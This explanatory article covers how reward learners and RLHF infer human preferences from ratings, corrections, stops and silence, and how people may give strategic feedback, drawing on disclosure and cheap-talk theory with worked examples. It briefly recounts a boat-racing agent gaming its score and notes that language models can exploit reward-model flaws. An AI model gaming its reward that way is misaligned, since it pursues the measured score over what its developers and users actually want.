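# Strategic feedback to AI systems that infer preferences from what people reveal or withhold

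## How an AI learns what people want from the signals they give

Strategic feedback is feedback that a person gives an AI system to influence what it does later. It arises with reward learners, systems that use human signals to infer what a person wants. A signal is anything the person does that the learner uses as evidence, such as a rating, a correction, a demonstration, a click, a stop command or even silence. Someone who knows that a system is learning from them has a reason to consider how it will interpret each signal, and may exaggerate, hold back or mislead. Machine learning researchers have mostly designed reward learners on the assumption that people do none of this. Economists have a theory of what people reveal and conceal when someone else will act on the information, but they developed it for cases like sellers and buyers, and it is not obvious how much of it applies to feedback.

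### Reward functions, and why designers learn them

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a reward function scores its behaviour with a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) define the reward function in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* as a map from trajectories to numbers, where a trajectory is one complete run of behaviour. If a robot can carry a cup across a rug or around it, the function gives each route a score, and the scores represent what the person wants and how strongly.

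Designers can write such a function by hand, but they often settle for something easy to measure and hope it is close enough. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for finishing. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It circled there, repeatedly catching fire and hitting other boats, and on average scored 20 percent more than human players. A video game at least has a score to start from. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what a suitable function would be for a household robot or for a car in busy city traffic, and even a rough answer is hard to give.

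The alternative is to learn the reward function from people. One way is to have them demonstrate the task, but Kaufmann and colleagues list several problems with this. More than one reward function can explain the same demonstration, someone must be able to do the task well, the learner has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator, and people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Judging behaviour is usually easier than performing it, which is why methods that show people some behaviour and ask what they think of it are popular.

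### From one choice to a belief

Most reward learners rest on a simple model of how people choose. The person faces a set of options and picks option c with a probability that rises steeply with its reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), where the sum runs over all the options c′.

This is the Boltzmann model. β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best one. The learner doesn't know the reward function r, so it starts with a probability for each candidate. After seeing a choice, it applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with that reward function would have made that choice, then rescaling the results so they add up to one.

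In the example of the robot and the rug, suppose there are only two candidates, "protect the rug" and "be quick". Under "protect the rug", the route around scores 2 and the route across scores 0. Under "be quick", the route around scores 0 and the route across scores 1. The learner starts with a probability of 50% for each candidate, and β is 1. The person is shown both routes and picks the one around.

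- If the person cares about the rug, the chance of that pick is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88.
- If the person cares about speed, it is 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27.
- The new probability of "protect the rug" is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%.

A second identical choice would bring it to about 91%. With β at 5 the first choice alone would give 99%, and with β at 0.1 it would give only 54%, so the result depends heavily on how consistent the designers assume people are. Adding 10 to the scores of both routes under either candidate would not change these probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons can therefore never reveal an absolute level of reward.

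In this example the learner knows the options because it displayed them, but often it has to guess what they were. Jeon and colleagues treat switching a robot off as a choice between stopping the robot and letting it carry on, so the robot learns that the person preferred to stop it. They warn that a learner that guesses the wrong set of options may infer the wrong reward. They also extend the formula to the meta-choice, the person's choice of which kind of feedback to give.

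### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of this approach is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to shape language models. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. First, people called annotators rank several outputs of a language model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several annotators judged the same output, the developers combine their verdicts. Third, they use the results to train a reward model, a second program that can score any output. Fourth, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards outputs that score well. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual statistical model for the third step, is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. In the fourth step, developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the original model,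 because a language model trained hard against an imperfect reward model can exploit its flaws, much as the boat did. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

RLHF is now one of several components of this stage of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; version dated November 2026) places it alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and reports that AI-generated judgements have replaced some human ones. But the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's paid crowd workers.

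### The assumption, and an everyday way to break it

The Boltzmann formula includes the person's reward, the options and β, but nothing about the learner. Two people with the same wishes and the same options should therefore behave alike, whether the system will discard their answer or change substantially in response to it. Researchers call such behaviour exogenous, meaning that the signal depends on what the person wants and the available options, not on how the learner will use it.

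Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. A recommender offers someone a cat video. They would enjoy it, but they don't click because they expect a click to fill their feed with cats, and they like plenty of other things better. Cen and colleagues call users naive if they pick whatever benefits them most at that moment, and strategic if they maximise their total benefit over the whole series of recommendations. The two behave identically when there is only one recommendation, because there are no later ones to influence.

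This can badly mislead a learner. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a click is worth 1 to someone who likes cat videos and −1 to someone who dislikes them, and a skip is worth 0 to both. With β at 2 and even prior odds, a learner that assumes users are naive will put the probability of dislike at 88% after a skip. But suppose every user expects a click to bring a flood of cat videos, which lowers the value of clicking by 3. Clicking is then worth −2 to the person who likes the videos and −4 to the person who doesn't, so both will almost certainly skip. The correct probability of dislike after a skip is just over 50%. The skip is almost no evidence of dislike, yet more skips of the same sort will make the learner more confident that the user dislikes cat videos.

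Researchers disagree about how common it is for users to behave strategically. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) says such behaviour is probably limited, if it exists at all, but nearly half of the people Cen and colleagues surveyed reported doing it.

Annotators who rank outputs for RLHF presumably have less incentive to steer the system than people who use a recommender, though they may still have some. A viewer who skips a cat video has to live with the resulting feed, while a paid annotator may never use the model that their rankings help to train. But Coyne discusses a possible instruction that asks annotators whether the system should be able to produce a given output, which is close to inviting them to think about the effect of their answer.

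### Games, types and equilibria

When people consider how the learner will respond before choosing a signal, the learner's best way of interpreting that signal depends on how people choose, and their choices depend on how the learner interprets signals. Economists call this a game, a situation in which two or more players each have options and receive payoffs that depend on what the others do. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) models a user and a platform as players in such a game. The platform first declares how it will turn the user's behaviour into recommendations, the user then decides how to behave, and each receives a payoff in every round.

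A player's type is the information relevant to the game that only that player knows. In the cat-video case, it is the user's taste. Suppose that out of every eight users, one is a fan who wants only cat videos, two are moderates who would enjoy a few, and five dislike them. The platform doesn't know any given user's type. It aims to please everyone, and overestimating how much a user likes cat videos is about as bad as underestimating it.

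An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would do better by switching strategies while the others keep theirs. In games with hidden types, the players' beliefs must also match how the types behave. In one equilibrium, the platform responds to a click with a feed full of cats and to a skip with a feed that has none. Fans click, and everyone else skips. The platform has no reason to change, since everyone who clicks is a fan and most who skip dislike cats. Moderates have no reason to change either, because they prefer a feed with no cats to one with only cats.

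But the same eight people could also be in a different equilibrium. In this one, the platform responds to a click by showing a few cat videos, so both moderates and fans click. Moderates outnumber fans among those who click, so showing a few is the platform's best response. Moderates are better off in this equilibrium and fans are worse off. So even knowing exactly what everyone wants may not be enough to tell what a skip means. Real users and platforms also may not have reached any equilibrium.

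Players share interests when they rank the outcomes alike, and their interests conflict when one player's gain is the other's loss. Most real cases lie somewhere between. The platform above has exactly the same interests as its users, yet the moderates in the first equilibrium still hide their taste. People can have reason to hold back even from a learner that shares their interests, if it responds too crudely to what they reveal. They have a further reason when a platform profits from keeping them watching longer than they would like.

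Cen and colleagues find that strategic users can raise a platform's payoff when their interests are close enough to the platform's and the algorithm stays fixed, because they supply cues that the platform would otherwise miss. Their strategic behavior causes problems when the platform changes its algorithm, because the existing data record how people responded to the previous algorithm.

### Noise, teaching, withholding and lying

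All of these can make a signal differ from what the simple model predicts. The person giving the signal is trying to do something different in each case, but people who write about unreliable feedback often don't distinguish between them.

- Noise is error without a purpose. The annotator is tired, or presses the wrong button.
- Teaching is choosing a signal because it will help the learner to understand. Someone demonstrating a route to a robot might swing much wider around the rug than they would if they were alone, to make the point unmistakable.
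- Withholding is not giving a signal that one could have given, as with the cat video. The person has asserted nothing false, although the learner may well end up with a false belief.
- Lying is sending a signal that the person expects the learner to take for something untrue, such as a thumbs-down on a song they love.

The last three are all strategic, and only the first fits the role that β normally plays. Some honest mistakes don't fit that role either. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that designers usually fix one β for all annotators and all comparisons. This treats errors as evenly scattered, but people's biases push their answers in particular directions. In Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict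 on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Neither finding is evidence of strategy, because a biased or inattentive annotator isn't trying to influence the outcome.

Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for answers that a language model flags as probably biased, so that these count for less. A similar fix might work for the skipped cat video, which carries almost no information once everyone is avoiding the flood. It would help little with a listener who reliably gives a thumbs-down to the songs they love, because the learner should then interpret a thumbs-down as a sign of liking, and no positive value of β will make it do that.

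Teaching an AI and lying to it can be hard to tell apart. In one example from Cen and colleagues, a TikTok user presses the heart on a video they didn't enjoy, because they like its creator and want to see more from them. The user is misreporting their opinion of that video but sincerely asking for more of the creator's videos. Some signals can be withheld but not faked. Anyone can fake a click, but only someone who can drive well can demonstrate good driving, and they may choose not to.

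The remaining empirical question is whether people's feedback becomes distorted when they know that a system is learning from them, and if so, in which of these ways and by how much. The design question is which rules for inferring what a person wants from their signals still give the right answer when the person knows the rule.

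## Treating the choice of signal, and silence, as evidence

A person who stops a robot has often decided against doing something else. If the robot's only control is an off switch, pressing it shows that the person would rather the robot stand still than carry on. If they could also have pushed it onto a different path, pressing the switch suggests that no push would have been good enough. The same command is therefore stronger evidence in the second case that the robot was near something very bad.

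Jeon and colleagues propose that when a robot can learn from more than one kind of feedback, it should also treat a person's choice of which kind to give (the meta-choice) as evidence about the reward. This fits their broader argument that people's words and actions get much of their meaning from the alternatives. A robot that never moves is obeying the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. What people haven't done can also be informative. If the short way across a room goes over a carpet and the carpet is pristine, people have presumably been walking around it, and the robot should too.

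Most reward learners use a signal-only reading, meaning they draw conclusions from the signal they received and ignore the other kinds of signal the person could have sent.

### Why the signals are not independent

A learner with several signals usually treats them separately. For each candidate reward function, it calculates the probability of each signal from that signal's own set of options, then multiplies the probabilities. This is valid if the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that once the person's reward function is known, one signal doesn't help predict the others.

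Jeon and colleagues consider it reasonable to infer nothing from the kind of feedback a person gives when the designers decide what to ask for, such as demonstrations first and comparisons later. The person considers only one kind of feedback at a time, so the kind is not evidence of what they want.

Treating signals as independent given the reward function stops being reasonable when the person can choose which signal to give. Someone who stops a robot probably won't correct it at the same moment, so one signal makes the other less likely even when the reward function is known. More importantly, the chance of a stop depends on what else the person could have done. The usual method compares stopping only with doing nothing, so it gives the same result whether or not the person could have corrected the robot.

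Jeon and colleagues treat the choice of signal as evidence only when people use the signals to communicate with the robot on purpose. Someone who walked around a carpet last month, for example, was not choosing to do that instead of pressing the robot's off switch.

### A choice in two stages

In their model, the person first chooses a kind of feedback and then a particular signal of that kind. The second stage is the ordinary Boltzmann formula, with a separate β for each kind. The first stage applies the same formula to the kinds themselves:

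P(Cᵢ | r) = exp(β₀ · V(Cᵢ, r)) / Σ exp(β₀ · V(Cⱼ, r)), where the sum runs over all the kinds Cⱼ.

Here Cᵢ is the set of signals of kind i, and V(Cᵢ, r) is how much that kind is worth to a person with reward function r. The parameter β₀ sets how reliably people pick the better kind. To find V, the learner calculates how often the person would choose each signal of that kind, allowing for mistakes, and averages the rewards of the resulting robot behaviour. A kind with one excellent option that people often miss may therefore be worth less than a kind with several dependable ones.

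The chance of a particular signal c of kind i is the product of the two stages:

P(c | r) = P(Cᵢ | r) · P(c | r, Cᵢ).

The learner then applies Bayes' rule as before. Modeling the stages separately lets designers account for two kinds of error. Someone may be good at judging whether to push a robot arm or switch it off, but push it clumsily because the arm is heavy. That person has a high β₀ and a low β for corrections.

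### Terrible lava or mild lava

Suppose a robot is about to cross some lava, and the learner doesn't know whether the person considers lava terrible or only mildly bad. It starts with even odds. The person can stop the robot, correct its route or do nothing. These invented numbers give the reward of each result:

| | If lava is terrible | If lava is mild |
|---|---|---|
| The robot continues | −3 | −1 |
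| The person stops it | 0 | 0 |
| The person makes the best correction | −2 | +1 |

The best correction shortens the robot's path through the lava but doesn't eliminate it. The correction is worth making if lava is mild, because the robot then reaches its goal. All the rationality parameters (β₀ and both βs) are 1. To keep the arithmetic short, each kind of feedback has the value of its best option, whereas Jeon and colleagues would take an average.

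The person stops the robot. A signal-only reading compares stopping with letting it continue:

- If lava is terrible, the chance of a stop is 1 / (1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95.
- If lava is mild, it is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.
- The new probability of "terrible" is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.73), or about 0.57.

This is barely above the starting point, because stopping beats continuing either way. The meta-choice adds a comparison between using the off switch and making a correction:

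- If lava is terrible, the chance of choosing the switch is 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.
- If lava is mild, it is 1 / (1 + e), or about 0.27.
- Multiplying the two stages gives 0.84 for terrible lava and 0.20 for mild lava, so the probability of "terrible" is about 0.81.

Most of the evidence therefore comes from the correction that the person didn't make.

The two-stage model handles silence more awkwardly because it groups doing nothing with the off switch, as if the person had first picked the switch and then decided not to press it. Putting stopping, correcting and doing nothing on a single menu may be more natural. The probability of "terrible" after a stop is then about 0.78, nearly the same as in the two-stage model. After silence, it is 0.15 if the person only had an off switch, but 0.32 if they could also have corrected the route. Silence is less reassuring when corrections are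 available because someone who thought the lava was mild would probably have made one.

### The gridworld experiment

Jeon and colleagues tested the model in a gridworld, a simulated map of squares on which an agent moves towards a goal. Some squares were lava, and the reward depended on both reaching the goal and avoiding the lava. A simulated person used the two-stage formula to choose between switching the agent off and making one of several corrections. One learner used the whole formula, while another used a signal-only reading.

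On one map, every correction went through lava, so stopping the agent was best. The learner that used the meta-choice became more confident that lava was bad than the other learner did. On another map, the researchers moved the lava so that correcting the agent was best. The person's decision not to use the off switch revealed how much they cared about reaching the goal. On both maps, the meta-choice helped the learner rule out more reward functions, and it later behaved better on new maps.

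The gain grew as β₀ increased. When β₀ was zero, the simulated person picked between the switch and the corrections at random, and the two learners did equally well.

In that experiment the learner knew the person's β₀, which a real learner would not. The researchers therefore ran a misspecification test, in which the learner's assumed value could be wrong. They gave the simulated person β₀ values from 0 to 7.5, had the learner assume values from 0 to 10, and averaged the results over 50 random reward functions. If the person did at least a moderate amount of meta-reasoning (thinking about which kind of feedback was best), a wrong value distorted the learner's beliefs very little. But if the person did none, assuming that they did caused large errors in both the learner's beliefs and its later behaviour.

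In the lava example, if someone tosses a coin to choose between the switch and a correction, their stop should leave the probability of "terrible" at 0.57, but a learner that assumes β₀ is 1 will put it at 0.81. A learner that interprets only the signal can miss information in the choice, but it won't treat a random choice as evidence. Jeon and colleagues conclude that ignoring the meta-choice is safer when people seem to be bad at meta-reasoning.

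These results show what the meta-choice could add in favourable conditions. The simulated people followed the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, and even in the misspecification test, the learner had only one number in that formula wrong. That test didn't include people who choose a kind of feedback for a completely different reason, such as convenience.

The simulated people also did not consider how the robot would interpret their feedback. Jeon and colleagues recognise that the kinds of feedback a robot can understand will influence what people do, but in their formula people respond only to which options are available. They value a stop for what happens when the robot stops, not for what the robot will conclude from it. A real person might stop a robot once, find that it now refuses to go anywhere near lava, and next time choose a correction or say nothing. A learner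 that kept using the formula would then misinterpret that choice.

### Recent work on several kinds of feedback

Recent research on combining kinds of feedback has mostly ignored the choice of which kind to give. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) used six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons between descriptions. A program generated each kind separately, so there was no choice of kind for the learner to interpret. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind and averaged the models' scores. The average did as well as the best single kind in one simulated walking task, but no better than a typical single kind in another.

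*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a teacher that chooses environments and pieces of feedback to narrow down the reward function at the lowest cost. The paper takes its formulas for demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops from Jeon and colleagues, and it still models a stop as a choice between switching the robot off and doing nothing. The learner treats each signal as a separate constraint on the reward function and infers nothing from the teacher's decision to send that kind of signal.

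Ignoring the choice of feedback type may well be right for a teacher like this. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the reward function most when there were only five pieces of feedback, and that comparisons did so when feedback was unlimited. A teacher might therefore send a demonstration because it is informative, not because the robot's other options are bad. A robot using the two-stage formula would wrongly treat that choice as evidence about the reward.

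The closest recent work to the meta-choice concerns when people intervene, not how. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that most methods treat a correction as a demonstration or a comparison and ignore the decision to intervene. They trained a model to predict when a person would correct a robot's movement, then used the actual time of the correction to infer where the person wanted the robot to go. Timing helped them identify what prompts people to intervene and guess the goal from the first moments of a correction, but it added little when they wanted to learn the goal more precisely. The decision to intervene is therefore useful evidence in some tasks, but the study did not test whether the choice between a stop and a correction is useful too.

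### Trainers who reward, punish or stay silent

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people to train a virtual dog to chase away rats that appeared at the edges of the screen. After each move, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Many trainers of real dogs give treats for good behaviour and rarely punish, so a missing treat is a sign that the dog did something wrong, whereas silence from a trainer who only punishes is a sign that it did something right.

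Loftin and colleagues describe a trainer with three numbers. ε (epsilon) is the chance that the trainer misjudges a move. μ+ is the chance that they stay silent when they think the move was right, and μ− is the chance that they stay silent when they think it was wrong. This gives:

- P(silence | right move) = (1 − ε) · μ+ + ε · μ−
- P(silence | wrong move) = ε · μ+ + (1 − ε) · μ−

A trainer who mostly rewards, with μ+ at 0.1, μ− at 0.9 and ε at 0.05, will be silent after 14% of right moves and 86% of wrong ones. If the learner thought a move equally likely to be right or wrong, silence should lower its probability of being right from 50% to 14%. If the trainer mostly punishes, with μ+ and μ− swapped, silence should raise it to 86%. If μ+ and μ− are equal, silence is no evidence either way.

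Volunteers mostly rewarded the dog in 125 of 227 training sessions, both rewarded and punished it in 93, mostly punished it in 6 and rarely did either in 3. But the researchers had deliberately recruited some experienced dog trainers. Among paid online workers who trained the same dog, 85% of sessions included both rewards and punishments and 14% were mostly rewards. Because mostly rewarding was more common than mostly punishing, silence was more often a sign of disapproval than of approval, but how strong a sign depended on who was training.

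Their best learner inferred this for each trainer. It took moves that explicit feedback had already shown to be right or wrong, checked which ones the trainer tended to leave without comment, and used that pattern to interpret silence elsewhere. In a study with 43 volunteers, 26 of whom finished training at least one dog, this learner reached fully correct behaviour in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that ignored silence.

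In a larger task with simulated trainers that mostly rewarded, the learner that inferred the trainer's habits took about 69 steps to identify the right behaviour, and one that ignored silence took about 153. A learner that wrongly assumed the trainer mostly punished failed in most runs, because it took the silence after each mistake as approval. As in the gridworld, ignoring silence was much safer than misreading it. Loftin and colleagues reduce the risk of misreading by estimating what silence means from each trainer's own record of feedback.

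This works less well if the person's habits change. In the larger of the two volunteer studies, trainers kept to one strategy in about 85% of sessions. But one participant described rewarding every correct move at first, then only some of them once the dog had improved, while ignoring mistakes throughout. Silence from that trainer is strong evidence of a mistake early on, but much weaker evidence later.

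*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) recommends something similar, on the grounds that gradually reducing praise saves the trainer effort and removes the need for a separate training phase. A learner that kept treating silence as disapproval might abandon the behaviour it had just learned.

### Innocent causes of silence

A trainer who holds back a treat may be using silence to communicate. But people also stay silent, or choose one kind of feedback over another, for reasons that have little to do with their preferences.

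Effort is an obvious influence on which feedback people give. Jeon and colleagues note that their model could include it, and that people may avoid a difficult kind of feedback unless it is especially informative. In the lava example, suppose a correction takes 2 units of effort. The person's stop should then raise the probability of "terrible" to only 0.64, but a learner that doesn't account for effort will still raise it to 0.81.

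Some evidence of this comes from people teaching other people. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) studied 104 pairs in which a teacher guided a learner through a game by sending messages. Teachers gave direct instructions in only 6% of episodes, and the study's explanation is that putting the best route into words is harder than describing which features are good. Teachers also tended to start by describing what was good, then switch to evaluating the learner's play as it improved. Their choice of feedback therefore depended on how hard it was to put into words and on the learner's progress, as well as on the reward.

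People also miss some of the corrections a robot needs, and how often they do so depends on the robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but its movements were planned in advance. They missed 11% of the needed corrections when the robot would have failed three quarters of the time without correction, and 3% when it would have failed a quarter of the time.

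The researchers expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss more of its mistakes. They suggest that people instead gave the worse robot the benefit of the doubt and waited until it was clearly about to fail.

This is a problem for learners that treat the absence of a correction as an endorsement. The miss rates imply that about a quarter of the worse robot's uncorrected attempts were failures, compared with about 1% for the better robot. The paper instead reports 4% for the worse robot and 7% for the better one, which is hard to reconcile with its miss rates. Its advice to trust silence less when the robot is highly competent rests on those reported figures, so the advice may be backwards.

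*Q-OIL* (2026) found that people tended to step in when a robot's progress stalled, though its experiment had only eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely. If this tendency is typical, a robot moving steadily towards the wrong object might get fewer corrections than one stuck beside the right object. The participants' action was better than the robot's in about 52–70% of corrections, so even an intervention was fairly noisy evidence that the robot was doing the wrong thing.

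Finally, people may not know that an option exists. Someone who doesn't know they can push the robot has not rejected a correction by stopping it, so the signal-only answer of 0.57 is right. If the learner assigns equal probability to the person knowing and not knowing, the answer is about 0.66. Designers could reduce this uncertainty by showing people their options, or by having the learner treat the lack of a correction as evidence only after the person has used one.

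The learner can't easily distinguish people who withhold a signal on purpose from people who were busy or didn't know about the option. This can prevent the unraveling that economists predict, in which everyone but the worst type speaks up because silence would count against them.

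## Why disclosure theory expects silence to give people away, and when it fails

Disclosure theory is the branch of economics that studies when people choose to reveal private information. In its basic model, a sender knows something that matters to a receiver, such as the quality of a product, and the receiver acts on what the sender reveals or on the sender's silence. In feedback, the person is the sender and the AI is the receiver. The theory's best-known result, unraveling, depends on several premises, and most kinds of feedback violate at least one.

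### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may say nothing or something like "there are at least six", but cannot lie. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

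Suppose the sender's type is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender can either prove their type or stay silent. The receiver then guesses the type as accurately as possible, and the sender earns the number guessed.

- If nobody reveals anything, the receiver's best guess is the average, 3. Types 4 and 5 can earn more by revealing.
- Once they do, silence comes only from types 1, 2 and 3, so the best guess after silence falls to 2. Type 3 now does better by revealing.
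- That leaves types 1 and 2. Silence is worth 1.5, so type 2 reveals.
- Only type 1 is left, and earns 1 with or without revealing.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them, but not misreport them. Any sender can get a payoff equal to their type by revealing it, so in equilibrium nobody gets less. Nobody gets more either, because the receiver's guesses must be right on average, and if one sender got more than their type, another would have to get less. Every sender's payoff therefore equals their type, and nobody gains by hiding information.

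Grossman stresses that buyers need no previous experience with the seller. They only have to consider which sellers would profit from saying nothing. If the same were true of feedback, an AI could interpret a person's silence from the start, without the record of past feedback that Loftin and colleagues' dog-training program needed.

The argument relies on five premises:

- The signal is verifiable, meaning that the sender can withhold it but not fake it.
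- The receiver knows that the sender has the information.
- Revealing it costs nothing.
- Every sender wants the receiver to think that their type is higher.
- The receiver is sceptical, which here means taking silence as a sign of the lowest type, and the sender knows this.

### Signals that anyone can send

If the senders in the example could claim any number without proof, all of them would claim to be a 5. The receiver would learn nothing from the claim, and the best guess would still be 3. Economists call statements cheap talk if they take no money or effort to make and nobody can check them.

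Cheap talk can convey some information if the two sides' interests partly agree. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) show that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges their type falls in. Suppose a person's taste for news is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and a recommender wants news to make up exactly a share t of their feed. The person wants a share of t + 0.1, and minds getting too much news as much as getting too little by the same amount.

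In equilibrium, this person has at most two distinct messages, "a little" and "a lot", with the boundary at t = 0.3. The recommender responds with the average of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. Someone at the boundary wants 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. More precise messages would not work, because people would exaggerate to get more news. A ten-point scale would therefore give this recommender no more information than two buttons. If the person wanted 0.25 more than the recommender did, even two buttons would be useless.

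When both sides want the same thing, the sender doesn't need proof. Mathis (2008) explains in *Full Revelation of Information in Sender-Receiver Games of Persuasion* that if each type of sender calls for a different response, cheap talk can reveal everything as long as no type would prefer to be mistaken for another. Ratings can therefore be good evidence, even though anyone could fake them, if the person only wants the AI to get things right.

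This matters because preferences are hard to verify. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a claim that a product will "make the buyer happy", which no third party can easily check. Someone's claim that they like cat videos is just as hard to check.

A demonstration can at least prove skill. Someone who drives a lap in 90 seconds proves they can drive at least that fast, much as the seller tells buyers that a box holds at least six apples. But the lap doesn't show how they would like a car to drive them to work. A few facts that explain preferences can also be verified. A test result can prove to a meal-planning app that someone is allergic to nuts, but nothing similar can prove that someone enjoys nuts.

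Grossman also considers sellers who can't prove their product's quality but can offer a warranty, which pays the buyer if the product breaks. Everyone can see whether the product breaks, so the warranty can replace a claim about quality that nobody can check. Similarly, Mathis mentions a seller who asks a buyer to post a bond equal to the budget the buyer reports, so that the buyer can't overstate it. People who rate songs or chatbot answers have nothing like this at stake.

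### When the person may have nothing to reveal

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings, because investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the model further. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, restate the model's main equation, which is easy to solve when the sender's type is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1.

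Let p be the probability that the sender is informed, meaning that they know their type and can prove it. Uninformed senders can only stay silent. Informed senders reveal types above a threshold t and hide those below it. The threshold follows from four facts:

- Uninformed senders are a fraction 1 − p of everyone, and their average type is 1/2.
- Informed senders below the threshold are a fraction p·t of everyone, and their average type is t/2.
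- The receiver's best guess after silence is the average over both groups, [(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t].
- A sender exactly at the threshold earns t by revealing and must do equally well by staying silent, so this guess equals t.

Rearranging gives p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

| Probability of being informed | Threshold, and best guess after silence | People who stay silent | Silent people who are hiding something |
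|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Informed senders whose types fall below the threshold stay silent, and the receiver can't tell them apart from uninformed senders. Even if only one sender in a hundred is uninformed, informed senders in the bottom 9% of types stay silent. In the example with types 1 to 5, if half of the senders are uninformed, informed senders of types 1 and 2 stay silent, and the receiver's best guess of a silent sender's type is about 2.6.

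This kind of uncertainty is common with feedback, because people are also silent when they are distracted or have no opinion. The miss rates in Wang, Wang and colleagues' robot-arm study suggest that p is around 0.9 or more for people whose only job is to watch one robot, but it must be much lower for someone cooking dinner while a robot cleans the floor.

A "no opinion" button wouldn't solve this, because anyone hiding an opinion could press it. Milgrom makes the same point about his own model, in which the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He admits that this is an extreme assumption.

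Later behaviour may help separate people who withheld information from people who had none. Jung and Kwon consider investors who learn bad news about a firm from a source other than its managers. If the managers then release information showing that things are less bad than investors feared, they must have been withholding it. Likewise, someone who rates no films until a recommender concludes that they hate comedies, and then immediately rates three comedies as average, probably had those opinions all along.

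A receiver's doubt about what the sender knows does not always let the sender hide information. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who secretly decides how much to learn and has limited ability to misreport the findings. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered. Dye's senders can hide what they know because some people are uninformed by chance, like someone who was out of the room. An annotator who decides to skim an answer is closer to Escudé's sender, who chooses what to learn.

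### When revealing has a cost

Economists also explain silence by the cost of revealing information, which can be high. A firm may have to pay auditors, or its competitors may exploit what it publishes. Verrecchia (1983) is the standard model. Suppose types are again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and revealing costs c. A sender at the threshold t earns t − c by revealing. Everyone below the threshold stays silent, so silence earns their average type, t/2. The sender at the threshold is indifferent between the two, so t = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the bottom 20% silent, and a cost of 0.5 keeps everyone silent.

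A small cost doesn't always stop unraveling. In the example with types 1 to 5, any cost c below 0.5 leaves the result unchanged, because type 2 still prefers 2 − c to the 1.5 it would get by staying silent. At a cost of 0.8, types 3 and above reveal while 1 and 2 stay silent.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines these costs with Dye's uncertainty by giving each sender a cost that only they know. If every sender has the same cost, the model becomes Verrecchia's. If the cost is zero for some senders and infinite for the rest, it becomes Dye's, because a sender with an infinite cost stays silent just as a sender with no information does.

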